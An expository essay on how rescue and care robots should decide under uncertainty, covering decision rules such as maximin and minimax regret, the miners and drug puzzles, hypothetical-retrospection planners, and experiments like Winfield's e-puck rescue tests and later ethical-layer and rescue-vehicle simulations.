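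Two other rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the chooser picks the option whose worst case is best. The cases here are states of the world, such as a bridge holding or collapsing. Another version of maximin, which comes up in work on self-driving cars, compares the worst-off people instead. The second rule, minimax regret, is based on the gap between an option's result in a given state and the best result any option would have given in that state. This gap is the option's regret, and the chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

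Suppose a flood has stranded ten people, and a robot can take them over a bridge that may collapse or in a small, slow boat. Anyone it leaves behind will drown.

| Plan | Saved if the bridge holds | Saved if it collapses | Largest regret | Expected survivors (80% chance that it holds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone over the bridge | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Four over the bridge, three by boat | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6.2 |
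| Four by boat | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A robot that maximises expected value sends everyone over the bridge. One that follows maximin uses only the boat, because four survivors is the best of the three worst cases. One that follows minimax regret splits the group.

Maximin looks too cautious here, because the robot would still use only the boat even if the bridge had a 99.9 per cent chance of holding. Minimax regret has a stranger defect. Suppose the robot could also wait for a ship that can reach all ten people, but only if the bridge has collapsed and cleared its path. The best result after a collapse is now saving all ten, so the largest regret from splitting the group rises to 7, while the largest regret from using only the boat stays at 6. Adding the ship therefore makes the robot switch from splitting the group to using only the boat, even though it does not choose to wait for the ship.

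Neither rule helps in the drowning case. Whichever person the robot goes to, the worst case is that nobody lives, the same as if it stays out of the water. The largest regret is one life for all three options, since either person might turn out to be the one it could have saved. Without probabilities, the robot can still apply HERA's Pareto principle, which requires it to enter the water but doesn't favor Spooner.

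### The miners and the drugs

A robot that maximises expected value will sometimes pick an option that cannot turn out best. The standard example comes from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980), and the philosopher Derek Parfit took it from him. Kolodny and MacFarlane began an argument about logic with it in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010).

Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the miners' shaft, all ten live. If they block the other, the water pours into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the miner lowest down drowns.

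If the miners are in shaft A with probability *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* of them on average. Blocking neither shaft saves nine for certain, so blocking A is better in expectation only if *p* is above 0.9. If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five on average, so the rescuers should leave both open. Under maximin and minimax regret, they should leave both open even when they are 95 per cent sure which shaft the miners are in and blocking it would save 9.5 on average.

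The rescuers know that leaving both shafts open is not the best thing they could do, because blocking the correct shaft would save one more miner. A robot that chose the action most likely to turn out best would therefore block a shaft, and half the time all the miners would drown.

Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case has the same structure but only one patient. A doctor, Jill, can give her patient John a drug that will relieve his disease without curing it. One of two other drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure counts as 1 and death as 0, each risky drug has an expected value of 0.5, so she should prefer the first drug if partial relief is worth more than 0.5. Since only one life is at stake, the puzzle does not come from trading one person's life against another's, as one might suspect in the mine.

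### Whether "ought" depends on the facts or the evidence

Kolodny and MacFarlane used the miners case to present a paradox. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other. So it seems that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, although they plainly ought to block neither.

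One response, which Kolodny and MacFarlane called objectivism, is that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, including those they do not know. The rescuers then ought to block the shaft that the miners are in, but this does not help them decide, because they do not know which shaft that is. The philosopher G. E. Moore had argued that we can be justified in thinking we ought to do something if it is probably what is actually best. But leaving both shafts open is certainly not what is actually best.

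Following Moore's reply would also lead to bad decisions on the road. At a blind crossroads in the country, there is very probably no car coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best, but hardly anyone would recommend it. If the only danger were a muddy puddle, speeding might be fine, because the worst outcome would be less bad, even though the outcomes would have the same probabilities and the same order from best to worst. Kolodny and MacFarlane took this explanation from Allan Gibbard, who pointed out that a ranking of options by their actual results does not show how bad the worst result is.

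The opposite view, subjectivism, is that people ought to do what is best given what they know at the time. This gives the right answer in the mine, but Kolodny and MacFarlane thought it could not make sense of advice. Suppose a rescuer concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open, and a man who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" depends on the rescuer's evidence, she was right and he is wrong, even though he knows where the miners are. The philosopher Judith Thomson said that when people asked for her moral advice, she took it to be "incumbent on me to find out what is the case", not only what they believed.

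Kolodny and MacFarlane argued that two senses of "ought", one for the facts and one for the evidence, are not enough. They imagined a second adviser, who does not know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuer does. He can see that sandbags at shaft A will give way later and let half the water into each shaft, so blocking A will guarantee nine survivors. When he tells the rescuer that she ought to block A, he is relying neither on all the facts nor on her evidence. He needs a third sense of "ought", and other advisers would need more, which Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

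Their own solution is to limit modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. On their account, what people ought to do depends on a body of information, and an "if" clause temporarily adds to it. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true because blocking A is best once the information that they are in A is added. The rescuers do not have that information, so they cannot conclude that they ought to block A and act on that conclusion, even if the miners are in A.

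Modus ponens is a lot to give up over one puzzle, and Willer (2012) replied that the miners puzzle gives no compelling reason to think the rule fails for sentences about what we ought to do. The debate continues, and *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) again treats the rule as invalid, using an "ought" that depends on how the context divides up the possibilities.

Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, defended the simpler answer that the two "if" sentences are false. Rescuers who block shaft A without knowing where the miners are have taken an irresponsible risk with ten lives, even if the miners turn out to be in A. They should feel guilty, and others should blame them. According to Andrić, the sentences seem true because we hear them as claims about which outcome would be best. Parfit had also taken this side when he introduced the case, writing that in deciding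 what to do "we should ask what is subjectively right".

Andrić admitted that not every case is like this. Oedipus did his best, on the evidence he had, to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but he did both. When he learned the truth, he judged that he had acted wrongly, whereas rescuers who left both shafts open would stand by their decision after learning which shaft the miners were in. Andrić did not explain this difference.

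A robot can act only on the information it has, so its program has to follow the evidence, though other people may later judge the result by the facts. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a guard who sees a villain pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and who can stop her only by shooting her. Rust has jammed the switch, so the shot would injure the villain for nothing, but the guard does not know this. A robot that fired in the guard's place would not have chosen badly, even though the result would be regrettable.

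In another of their cases, a robot has all the facts and still cannot work out what to do. An engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software for controlling railway switches, along with its source code. The robot must detain her if any input could make the software send a train onto a closed track, and must otherwise let her go. No program can answer that question correctly for every piece of software it might receive.

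The proof relies on a result of Alan Turing's. Suppose a program H could always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a new program that reads a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite: it runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, the new program would stop only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. In practice the robot could refuse any software it cannot prove safe, though it would sometimes detain an honest engineer. This is another decision under uncertainty, even though the robot has all the facts.

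Following the evidence can also be hard. Some utilitarians turned to expected utility because nobody can know all the actual consequences of an action, but the philosopher Fred Feldman argued that this does not make their theory any easier to put into practice. The NS-4 seems to be an exception because it already has the two numbers it needs. A real robot would first have to work them out within a few seconds, before they went out of date.

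### When to keep looking

A robot that lacks facts can sometimes find them before it chooses. Suppose it knows that one of two people in the water has a 45 per cent chance of survival if rescued and the other has 11 per cent, but not which is which. If it rescues one at random, the expected number of survivors is (0.45 + 0.11) ÷ 2 = 0.28. If it finds out first, it can go to the person with the better chance, but both people's chances fall while it looks.

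Let *f* be the fraction of their original chances that remains after the delay. Looking first gives 0.45*f* expected survivors, which is more than the 0.28 from choosing at random only if *f* is above about 0.62. If every ten seconds of delay removes a tenth of whatever chance is left, looking first is better only if the robot finds out within about 45 seconds.

More generally, if the better chance is *p* and the worse one is *r*, looking first pays only if

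*f* > ½ + *r* ÷ 2*p*

The right-hand side is always at least a half. So in a choice like this, the robot should never accept a delay that halves both people's chances, however much it would learn. When *r* is close to *p*, almost any delay is too long, because it matters little which person the robot picks.

Looking first is worth even less delay if the robot's sensors are unreliable. If a scan identifies the right person only 80 per cent of the time, looking first gives (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.11)*f* = 0.382*f*, so it is worthwhile only if at least 73 per cent of the chances remain. Less delay is also justified if the robot already has a good idea of which person is stronger. If it is 80 per cent sure and could make certain by looking, at least 85 per cent of the chances must remain for looking to be worthwhile.

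In the mine, a reliable report of the miners' position would raise the expected number of survivors from nine to ten, so the rescuers should not wait for it if the lowest miner would drown in the meantime. Someone who ought to act on the evidence can therefore still have a good reason to ask for advice, though sometimes there is good reason not to ask.

This partly solves the problem Clarke called paralysis by analysis. Before it starts looking, the robot can work out the longest time that looking could be worthwhile, and stop at that point. It also needs to refuse to reconsider its choice, as Asimov described in *The Robots of Dawn*, because real robots have kept changing direction in tests.

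### How wrong the survival estimates would have to be

The NS-4's percentages might be wrong. They are well calibrated if about 45 in every hundred people given a 45 per cent chance survive. Poor calibration would not make the robot's choice wrong here as long as its estimates put Spooner and Sarah in the right order and neither could survive unaided. If all its estimates were twice as high as they should be, Spooner's true chance would be 22.5 per cent and Sarah's 5.5 per cent, and the robot should still go to him.

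The robot's errors would reverse the choice only if they were large and favoured one person over the other. If its estimate for Spooner was right, Sarah's true chance would have to be more than four times its estimate for her. If it overrated him and underrated her by the same number of percentage points, each estimate would have to be off by more than 17. Errors that large seem unlikely to arise at random in a decent system, but a bias against one kind of person could easily produce them. A robot tested mainly on adults, for example, might badly misjudge how long a child can survive in cold water.

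Such a bias could also be hard to detect, because the robot learns whether its estimates were right only for the people it rescues. If it underestimates its chances of saving children, it will usually save an adult instead when it has to choose, and it will never find out that it could have saved the child. Its makers would need other evidence, such as rescues where a child was the only person in danger or records from human lifeguards.

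A robot's estimates can be well calibrated and still not lead to good choices. A robot might meet equal numbers of people like Spooner and people like Sarah, and give each a 28 per cent chance of surviving if rescued. Its estimates would be perfectly calibrated, because 28 per cent of the whole group would survive if rescued, but they would give it no reason to choose one person over another. A rescue robot also needs estimates that separate the people it can probably save from those it probably can't.

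A robot that knows its estimates are unreliable can sensibly correct them by moving them towards the average for people in such accidents. Suppose that average is 25 per cent and the robot gives each of its own estimates half the weight. Spooner's chance falls to 35 per cent and Sarah's rises to 18. The gap halves, but the order would stay the same whatever weights the robot used, because Spooner's estimate is above the average and Sarah's is below it.

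The order could change if both estimates were above the average and one was much less reliable than the other. If the average was 5 per cent and the estimate for Spooner was worthless, the robot should put his chance at 5 per cent. If its estimate for Sarah was reliable, it should then go to her.

### Looking back from each possible outcome

Andrić defended the rescuers by asking how they would judge their decision after learning where the miners were. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this kind of looking back into a method, hypothetical retrospection, which he set out in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). The person deciding imagines each way things could turn out and asks whether, looking back from that outcome, her decision would be defensible given what she knew when she made it.

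Hansson gives the example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss, where heads wins a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins nothing. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can defend her choice because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple, a defence she would not have if she had taken the apple. The chooser should therefore toss the coin, and can see this without deciding how many apples a holiday is worth.

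Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned the method into a program. It works as follows:

1. For every action, the program takes a list of the ways things could go, which they call branches, with a probability for each.
2. For every branch, it forms an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there.
3. It compares this argument with the arguments for other actions. One argument defeats another if its branch turned out better by some moral theory and its action could also have been expected to do better by that theory.
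4. It chooses an action that no argument defeats on any branch. If there is none, it chooses the action with the greatest total probability of ending in an undefeated branch.

The second half of step 3 excuses bad luck. Suppose the NS-4 goes to Spooner and he dies anyway. Sarah might have lived if it had gone to her, but it had no reason to expect that, so its argument is not defeated. If it goes to Sarah and she dies, it has no such excuse. Going to Sarah therefore leads to a defeated argument 89 per cent of the time and going to Spooner never does, so the program would choose Spooner.

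If the only theory is one that maximises expected value, the program always picks an action with the highest expected value. Such an action cannot lose at step 3, and any other action has at least one branch that does. The method changes the result only when the program uses more than one theory, or treats some goods as beyond comparison with others, as Hansson did with the holiday and the apple.

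Kolker and colleagues tried the program on a university library system. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system's loan records show that other students all borrowed the same book. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will read it, which would raise her chance of passing from 30 to 70 per cent. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the others will discover how the system used their data.

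With the recommendation, the student's overall chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent. When only passing counted, the program recommended the book. It still did so when discovery was as bad as passing was good, since 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 is more than the 0.30 without the recommendation. When discovery was five times as bad, the total fell to 0.29 and the program did not recommend the book. Nor did it when discovery was so bad that no failed test could outweigh it.

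Finally, they made passing the only benefit again but added a rule against misusing personal data. Recommending the book breaks that rule in every possible outcome, so every argument for it fails. The argument for keeping quiet fails only if the student fails, which has a 70 per cent chance of happening. The program kept quiet because that gave a 30 per cent chance of a defensible outcome, while recommending the book gave none.

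The same reasoning would have a drastic effect on the robot's choice in the water. Suppose its designers add a rule against leaving a child behind and rank it equally with saving lives. Going to Spooner breaks the rule whatever happens, so it can never be defensible. Going to Sarah is defensible if she lives, so the robot would choose her whether her chance of survival was 11 per cent or 1 per cent. Spooner might welcome that choice at 11 per cent, but making it even at 1 per cent amounts to the strict rule that few people would accept.

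Kolker and colleagues saw a related problem with goods beyond comparison. Their program would give up a lifetime's supply of free apples for the slightest chance of the holiday. The program also accepts probabilities in words, using a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent in which "almost certainly not" means 7 per cent, give or take 5. Sarah's 11 per cent falls just inside that range.

### Plans with several steps

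Most rescues involve more than one decision. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the program to whole plans using a Markov decision process, which models a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action will lead from one situation to another. A plan specifies what to do in every situation at every moment. The planner first discards any plan if another is better on at least one moral consideration and no worse on the rest. It then compares the remaining plans by looking back from the end of each possible course of events.

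Each plan gets a "non-acceptability" score, which reflects how likely it is to end in an outcome where somebody could fairly object to the decision. A lower score is better. Designers can also rank the theories, in which case a lower-ranked theory matters only if there is no objection under the higher-ranked ones.

Another test of the planner involves two people in danger and not enough help for both. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die before his next delivery, 200 minutes away. His neighbour Carla has some, and he could take it from her house without permission. In the model, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, and Carla has a 10 per cent chance of dying if he takes hers. He has a 20 per cent chance of being caught on the way. He can also leave money, which may not cover the cost.

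| What the planner considered | Plan it chose | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both equally, with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, then Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

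Kolker and colleagues thought it intuitive that the planner should favour Hal when he and Carla counted equally, because his life is in greater danger. But on a scale where a death counts as 10, stealing the insulin improved Hal's expected score by only about 1.3 and worsened Carla's by 1.1. Hal gains little because he often dies even if he tries to steal it. A slightly higher risk to Carla would have made stealing the worse choice overall.

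The two plans with zeros in the table are still open to criticism. When Carla comes first, any risk to her rules out the theft, so Hal has to wait at home and will almost certainly die. Nobody can object within the model, because the ranking already determines whose objections count. A robot that ranked Sarah's welfare above Spooner's in this way would also get a perfect score for leaving him.

The planner took less than a tenth of a second on these problems, which had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expected the computation to grow exponentially as problems got larger and recommended the method only for small ones. They also simplified Hansson's method by looking back only from the end of each course of events, although he wanted people to look back from moments along the way as well.

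### A patient now or patients later

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a choice in which some of the people at risk have not yet called for help. A care robot looks after three patients in separate hospital rooms. The heart of one patient has stopped. The robot is with him and has enough power to revive him, but not to get back to its charging station afterwards. If it leaves to recharge, it will be able to revive other patients who will probably need reviving later.

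If every revival attempt is equally likely to succeed, a robot that maximises expected survivors should recharge whenever running flat would prevent more than one later attempt on average. If it would prevent 1.2, for example, the robot should leave a dying man to plug itself in. Baum and colleagues thought that at least some ethicists would reject this, and that even those who accepted it should not want a robot built that way, because people who saw it leave would stop trusting it.

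The argument from trust is itself about consequences. If people stop calling the robot, it saves fewer of them, and a calculation that included this might favour staying. Trust could also suffer if later patients called for help and the robot was in another room with a flat battery. I think a better reason to stay is that the man in front of the robot certainly needs help, while the later patients are only predicted. If the forecast of 1.2 is more than 20 per cent too high, recharging is the wrong choice, whereas only a far larger error would reverse the choice between Spooner and Sarah. A robot with a flat battery might also still be able to call a nurse for the next patient.

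Baum and colleagues wanted the robot to follow explicit principles, such as answering any high-priority request. But the robot cannot tell how urgent a request is until it reaches the patient. Its designers don't let patients declare their own priority, because they would be tempted to call everything an emergency. The principles therefore refer to the facts, as objectivists would wish, but the robot has only probabilities to act on.

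Their solution is for the robot to work out what the principles would require in each possible case. It weights each resulting reason by multiplying the probability of the case by the importance of the principle. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a patient needs reviving and a 90 per cent chance that he wants a glass of water, for which the robot should not run its battery flat. If the first principle is 20 times as important as the second, the reasons weigh 0.1 × 20 = 2 for going and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for recharging, so the robot goes. It records these reasons and can later use them to explain what it did.

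The miners example shows that such a method has to consider how much worse the other actions would be in each case, as well as which action is best. If the miners are in shaft A, the best action is to block A, and if they are in B, it is to block B. Leaving both shafts open is not best in either case, so a robot that considered only the best action would block one at random and save five miners on average, instead of the nine it would save by leaving both open.

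## Robots tested on saving one of two people

A robot that keeps reconsidering whom to save can fail to save either person, even when it has time to reach one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) showed this in *Towards an Ethical Robot* with three small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A (for Asimov) was the rescuer. H and H2 stood in for humans and drove towards a hole they could not sense.

The hole was a virtual 60 cm square in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The researchers gave A the hole's position, and a camera system supplied the positions and headings of the other robots. H and H2 automatically turned away from anything that came close, so A could rescue one of them by driving into its path.

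### The consequence engine

A's ordinary controller drove it towards a goal beyond the hole. A second program, the consequence engine, could change which action the controller chose. It contained a simulation of the arena and the robots, and twice a second it went through these steps:

1. It read the current position and heading of every robot.
2. It simulated about 30 actions that A could take next, looking ten seconds ahead each time.
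3. It scored each action by the danger that the simulation predicted for each robot.
4. It passed the scores to the controller, which carried out the best action.

Each action was a drive to a point on a grid around the hole and the goal. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each.

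Winfield and colleagues explained the scoring using an example in which a robot and one human are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide and neither falls |
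| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls |

Winfield and colleagues gave the robot a simple if-then rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. In this example, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, although two other actions would have been safer for the robot. The researchers thought this matched Asimov's First Law remarkably well, but they did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

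The rule does not specify how to handle two humans. If we add their scores, heading for H gives 4 + 10 = 14, heading for H2 also gives 14, and standing still gives 20. Like the duty to save Ann or Ben, the rule then forbids standing still and leaves the two rescues tied.

The e-pucks used a somewhat different calculation, which *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes as a weighted sum of four things: how close an action brought robot A to its goal, whether it put A in danger, whether it left another robot in danger, and how close it brought A to the other robots. A took the action with the highest total. Closeness to another robot counted only when the simulation predicted that the other robot was about to come to harm, and it then counted for more than closeness to the goal.

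### Thirty-three runs with two robots in danger

With only H in the arena, A left its route, headed H off and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run. The researchers then added H2, placed it at the same distance from the hole as H, and ran the test 33 times. A saved at least one robot in 19 runs (58 per cent), including 3 (9 per cent) in which it saved both. In the other 14 runs it saved neither.

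In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) wrote that in those 14 runs there was clearly time to rescue one of the two. If A could always have reached one robot by going straight to it, A would have saved at least 33 in total. It saved 22, so turning back and forth prevented at least a third of the rescues it could have made.

With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 59 per cent. The researchers also deliberately balanced the two dangers, so the observed rate does not show how often a robot would fail when the dangers are less evenly matched.

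Winfield and colleagues attributed A's failures to its consequence engine, which favoured neither H nor H2, so A tried to rescue both at once and missed both. Some press reports instead described A as "fretting" over its decision. The researchers attributed A's successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so sometimes the engine detected danger to H or H2 first and A happened to reach that robot.

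In the videos, A started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other almost immediately, and turned. Winfield later explained to the engineering magazine Create Digital that the robot recalculated everything "every half a second, from scratch". The program gave no weight to the fact that A had already set off towards H.

### Why recalculating makes a robot turn round

A's first movement towards H should have broken the tie, but A could travel at most 10 cm per second, or 5 cm between calculations. Detecting the danger to H2 late, or making a modest error in predicting its path, could outweigh that lead. If A then turned back, it lost a second, half going out and half returning, while H and H2 each came about 7 cm closer to the hole.

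Adding up the pulls may have made things worse. The pull towards the goal was proportional to distance. Suppose the pulls towards H and H2 were too, and the two robots were 100 cm apart. A's distances from them add up to 100 cm if A is right next to H (0 + 100), halfway between them (50 + 50) or anywhere else on the line joining them. The total pull is therefore the same whether A finishes rescuing H or stays in the middle, where it helps nobody.

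The predictions were also flawed because each simulation assumed that A would continue an action for the full ten seconds, when A could abandon it after half a second. The prediction that going to H would save H was therefore true only if A kept going. A could make a series of choices that each looked correct and still save no one. Speedy's constant corrections in "Runaround" similarly get it nowhere.

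Recalculating twice a second did, however, let the engine correct its errors as A got closer. The simulation assumed that H would travel in a straight line at a constant speed, which H did not quite do. Without recalculating, a robot might have missed H even when H was the only one in danger.

### What the remedies cost

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed A to prefer one robot, but they decided against it because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a good reason not to let an engineer decide that, say, children come first, but a weaker reason to let A keep turning round, since hardly any ethical view recommends saving neither person when one could be saved.

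The simplest remedy is to make the robot stick to its first choice. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015), a set of slides for a workshop in Vienna, calls this "just as bad", a move "from indecision to uni-decision". A robot that never reconsiders cannot respond if the facts change. Suppose the NS-4 is swimming towards Spooner when it detects that he has died. It would continue to his body even though Sarah still had an 11 per cent chance of survival.

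The robot could more sensibly commit to saving one person, rather than to following one route, until that person is safe or beyond help. It can then keep correcting its path to H without choosing again between H and H2. After rescuing H, it can also go on to H2, as A did in the three runs in which it saved both.

Even in this version, suppose Spooner's chance of survival fell from 45 to 5 per cent. Sarah would then have the better chance, but the robot would keep trying to save Spooner because he was not beyond help.

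A minimum margin for switching deals with that case. Suppose the NS-4 turns round only if the other person's chance of survival is more than 10 percentage points higher, after allowing for the time lost in turning. It would leave Spooner if he had a 5 per cent chance and Sarah had 20, but not if she had 11. Staying would reduce the expected number of survivors by at most 0.1. The margin has to be larger than the usual errors in the robot's estimates, or the robot will still keep turning, but with a very large margin it would in effect stick to its first choice.

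Choosing at random in a tie works only if the robot then sticks to its choice, as Asimov's robots do in *The Robots of Dawn*. In the experiment, noise already broke many of the near-ties at random, but the robot, A, had no way to stick to the result.

| Remedy | Does it stop the turning? | Cost when new information arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Never reconsider the first choice | Yes | The robot may pursue someone who is safe or dead |
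| Stick to one person until they are safe or beyond help | Yes | It ignores large changes in the two people's chances |
| Switch only for a gain above a margin | Yes, if the margin exceeds the errors | It gives up gains smaller than the margin |
| Choose at random in a tie | Only if the choice then stands | Depends on the rule for keeping to the choice |

A robot is most likely to keep turning between two people when the options are nearly equal, which is also when its choice least affects the expected number of survivors. In the drowning case, a gap of 34 points would usually keep the NS-4 on course. In a near-tie, almost any rule that makes the robot stick with its choice would save about as many people as any other, and far more than A saved.

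### What a proof could guarantee

Experiments cover only the runs actually performed, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine so they could check it with a model checker. This software goes through every possible execution of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds.

They replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

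They also replaced the weighted sum with an order of priority that put both humans ahead of the robot and ranked the humans equally. The engine first kept the actions with the least total harm to humans, then narrowed those to the ones with the least harm to the robot. From the remaining actions, the robot took the one that brought it closest to its goal. In this ordering, no benefit to the robot can make up for harm to a human, though a weighted sum can have the same effect if it gives enough weight to human harm.

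Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because humans sometimes did fall. In several situations the hole lay between the robot and a human, so the robot could not go straight to the human without falling in. Dennis and colleagues did prove, for each human, that if the robot believed this human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, the human did not fall.

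The researchers had not expected the guarantee to hold for both humans, because they thought the robot would sometimes have to leave one at risk. But whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, the hole blocked the robot's way to the second. The robot never had to choose between two people it could reach, so the proof does not show how it would choose.

A second tool calculated the probabilities. The first human never fell, and the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. The difference arose because, before anyone was in danger, the robot always went to the same far corner, which was the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its path to the second human.

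The engine gave the two humans equal priority, yet one was perfectly safe and the other usually fell. A rule about how to reach a goal had in effect determined who would be saved before the rescue began. Dennis and colleagues noted that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares. Designers who inspected only the order of priority would have missed the problem.

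They then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The engine selected an action that it predicted would let a human fall only when it predicted the same for every other action.

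This guarantees that the engine applies its priorities correctly to its predictions, but not that the predictions are true. The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that the engine could not foresee that an action might lead to a situation with only bad options left. In the e-puck experiment, the harm came from a sequence of choices, each of which might have passed such a test. The grid could not reproduce that failure well, because a robot that can cross it in one step loses little time by turning round.

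Strict priorities also have a drawback. The robot would fall into the hole rather than bump gently into a human, and the language Dennis and colleagues used could not express an exception for this case.

### A separate ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, put the ethical checks in a separate layer that reviews the actions proposed by the rest of the robot's software. Engineers can inspect this layer on its own and use it as a fail-safe. The researchers tested it with two humanoid NAO robots, one standing in for a human.

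*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) compares the two designs. The e-puck evaluated every point on its grid, while the NAO sampled at most five: two fixed locations, one of them dangerous, and three points on the human's predicted path. The NAO inferred where the human was going from the direction of the human's gaze, and discarded any point it could not reach before the human.

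For each option, the layer predicted how far from the dangerous location the human would end up. If this distance is *d* metres, the human's safety is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the dangerous location, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an option left the human within about 36 cm of the danger, where the value is 0.75 or below, its score depended only on the human's safety. Otherwise, its score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot was obeying an order.

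Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments to test the order of Asimov's laws. The robot avoided danger when nobody needed it, but walked into danger when the human ordered it to. It also approached the dangerous location to stop the human from getting there. In the last experiment, the human ordered the robot to go to the safe location, then headed for the dangerous one. The robot stopped the human before carrying out the order. The robot in the film also overrode Spooner's order so that it could save him, but it could have saved Sarah by obeying, whereas the experiment had no second person to save.

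The layer imposed its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This margin was meant to keep small errors from making the robot switch back and forth, and it seems to have worked with one human. With two humans in equal danger, the rule could fail badly. Neither rescue would score 0.2 more than the other, so the layer would impose neither, and the robot would carry on with whatever it was already doing. In a rescue conflict, the margin should compare a new target with the current one instead of comparing the two best options.

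In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues developed the layer further so that people could check its reasoning. This helps an investigator find out why the robot did not save someone when something has gone wrong.

Students at the University of Bergen in Norway tested the ethical layer with two humans. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that had to keep people from walking into lava on a grid. The robot moved only one square at a time, no faster than the humans. A human one square from the lava was in high danger, and a human two squares away was in low danger. The robot went first to whoever was in higher danger. If both were in equal danger, it went to whichever human the program had considered last.

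This tie-break is quick but not random. If the program always considers people in the same order, the same person loses every tie. The danger levels also measure how close people are to the lava, not whether the robot can still reach them. A robot that ranks people this way may run to someone it can no longer save and leave someone it could have saved. Ranking people by how much a rescue attempt would raise their chance of survival would avoid this mistake. In one run that Alvarez and colleagues illustrated, the robot failed to save the second human.

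The robot also rescued people who did not need it. When a human's path ran close to the lava but was safe, the robot still blocked the way. Widening the danger zone gives the robot more time to act but produces more false alarms. In a rescue conflict, a false alarm could be deadly, because the robot might leave Ben in danger to stop Ann from walking safely beside the lava. Ordering the robot to stop would not help, since the First Law outranks the Second.

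### Keeping a commitment to one victim

A newer, larger simulation tested whether a rescuer should stick to its first target. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared five programs for controlling a rescue vehicle in 1,000 random scenarios. Each scenario had five victims on a 20-by-20 grid, and a user assigned one of them to the vehicle. The vehicle had 45 units of time to pick up any victim and could carry two. Some squares were hazardous, and the vehicle had a rule to avoid them.

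In one version of the test, crossing a hazardous square broke the rule but took no extra time. The programs rescued the assigned victim at these rates:

| Program | Diverts to other victims? | Avoids hazardous squares? | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
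| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful program also rescued more people than the utilitarian-deontic one, averaging 1.54 per scenario against 1.36, even though it turned down some rescues to keep its commitment.

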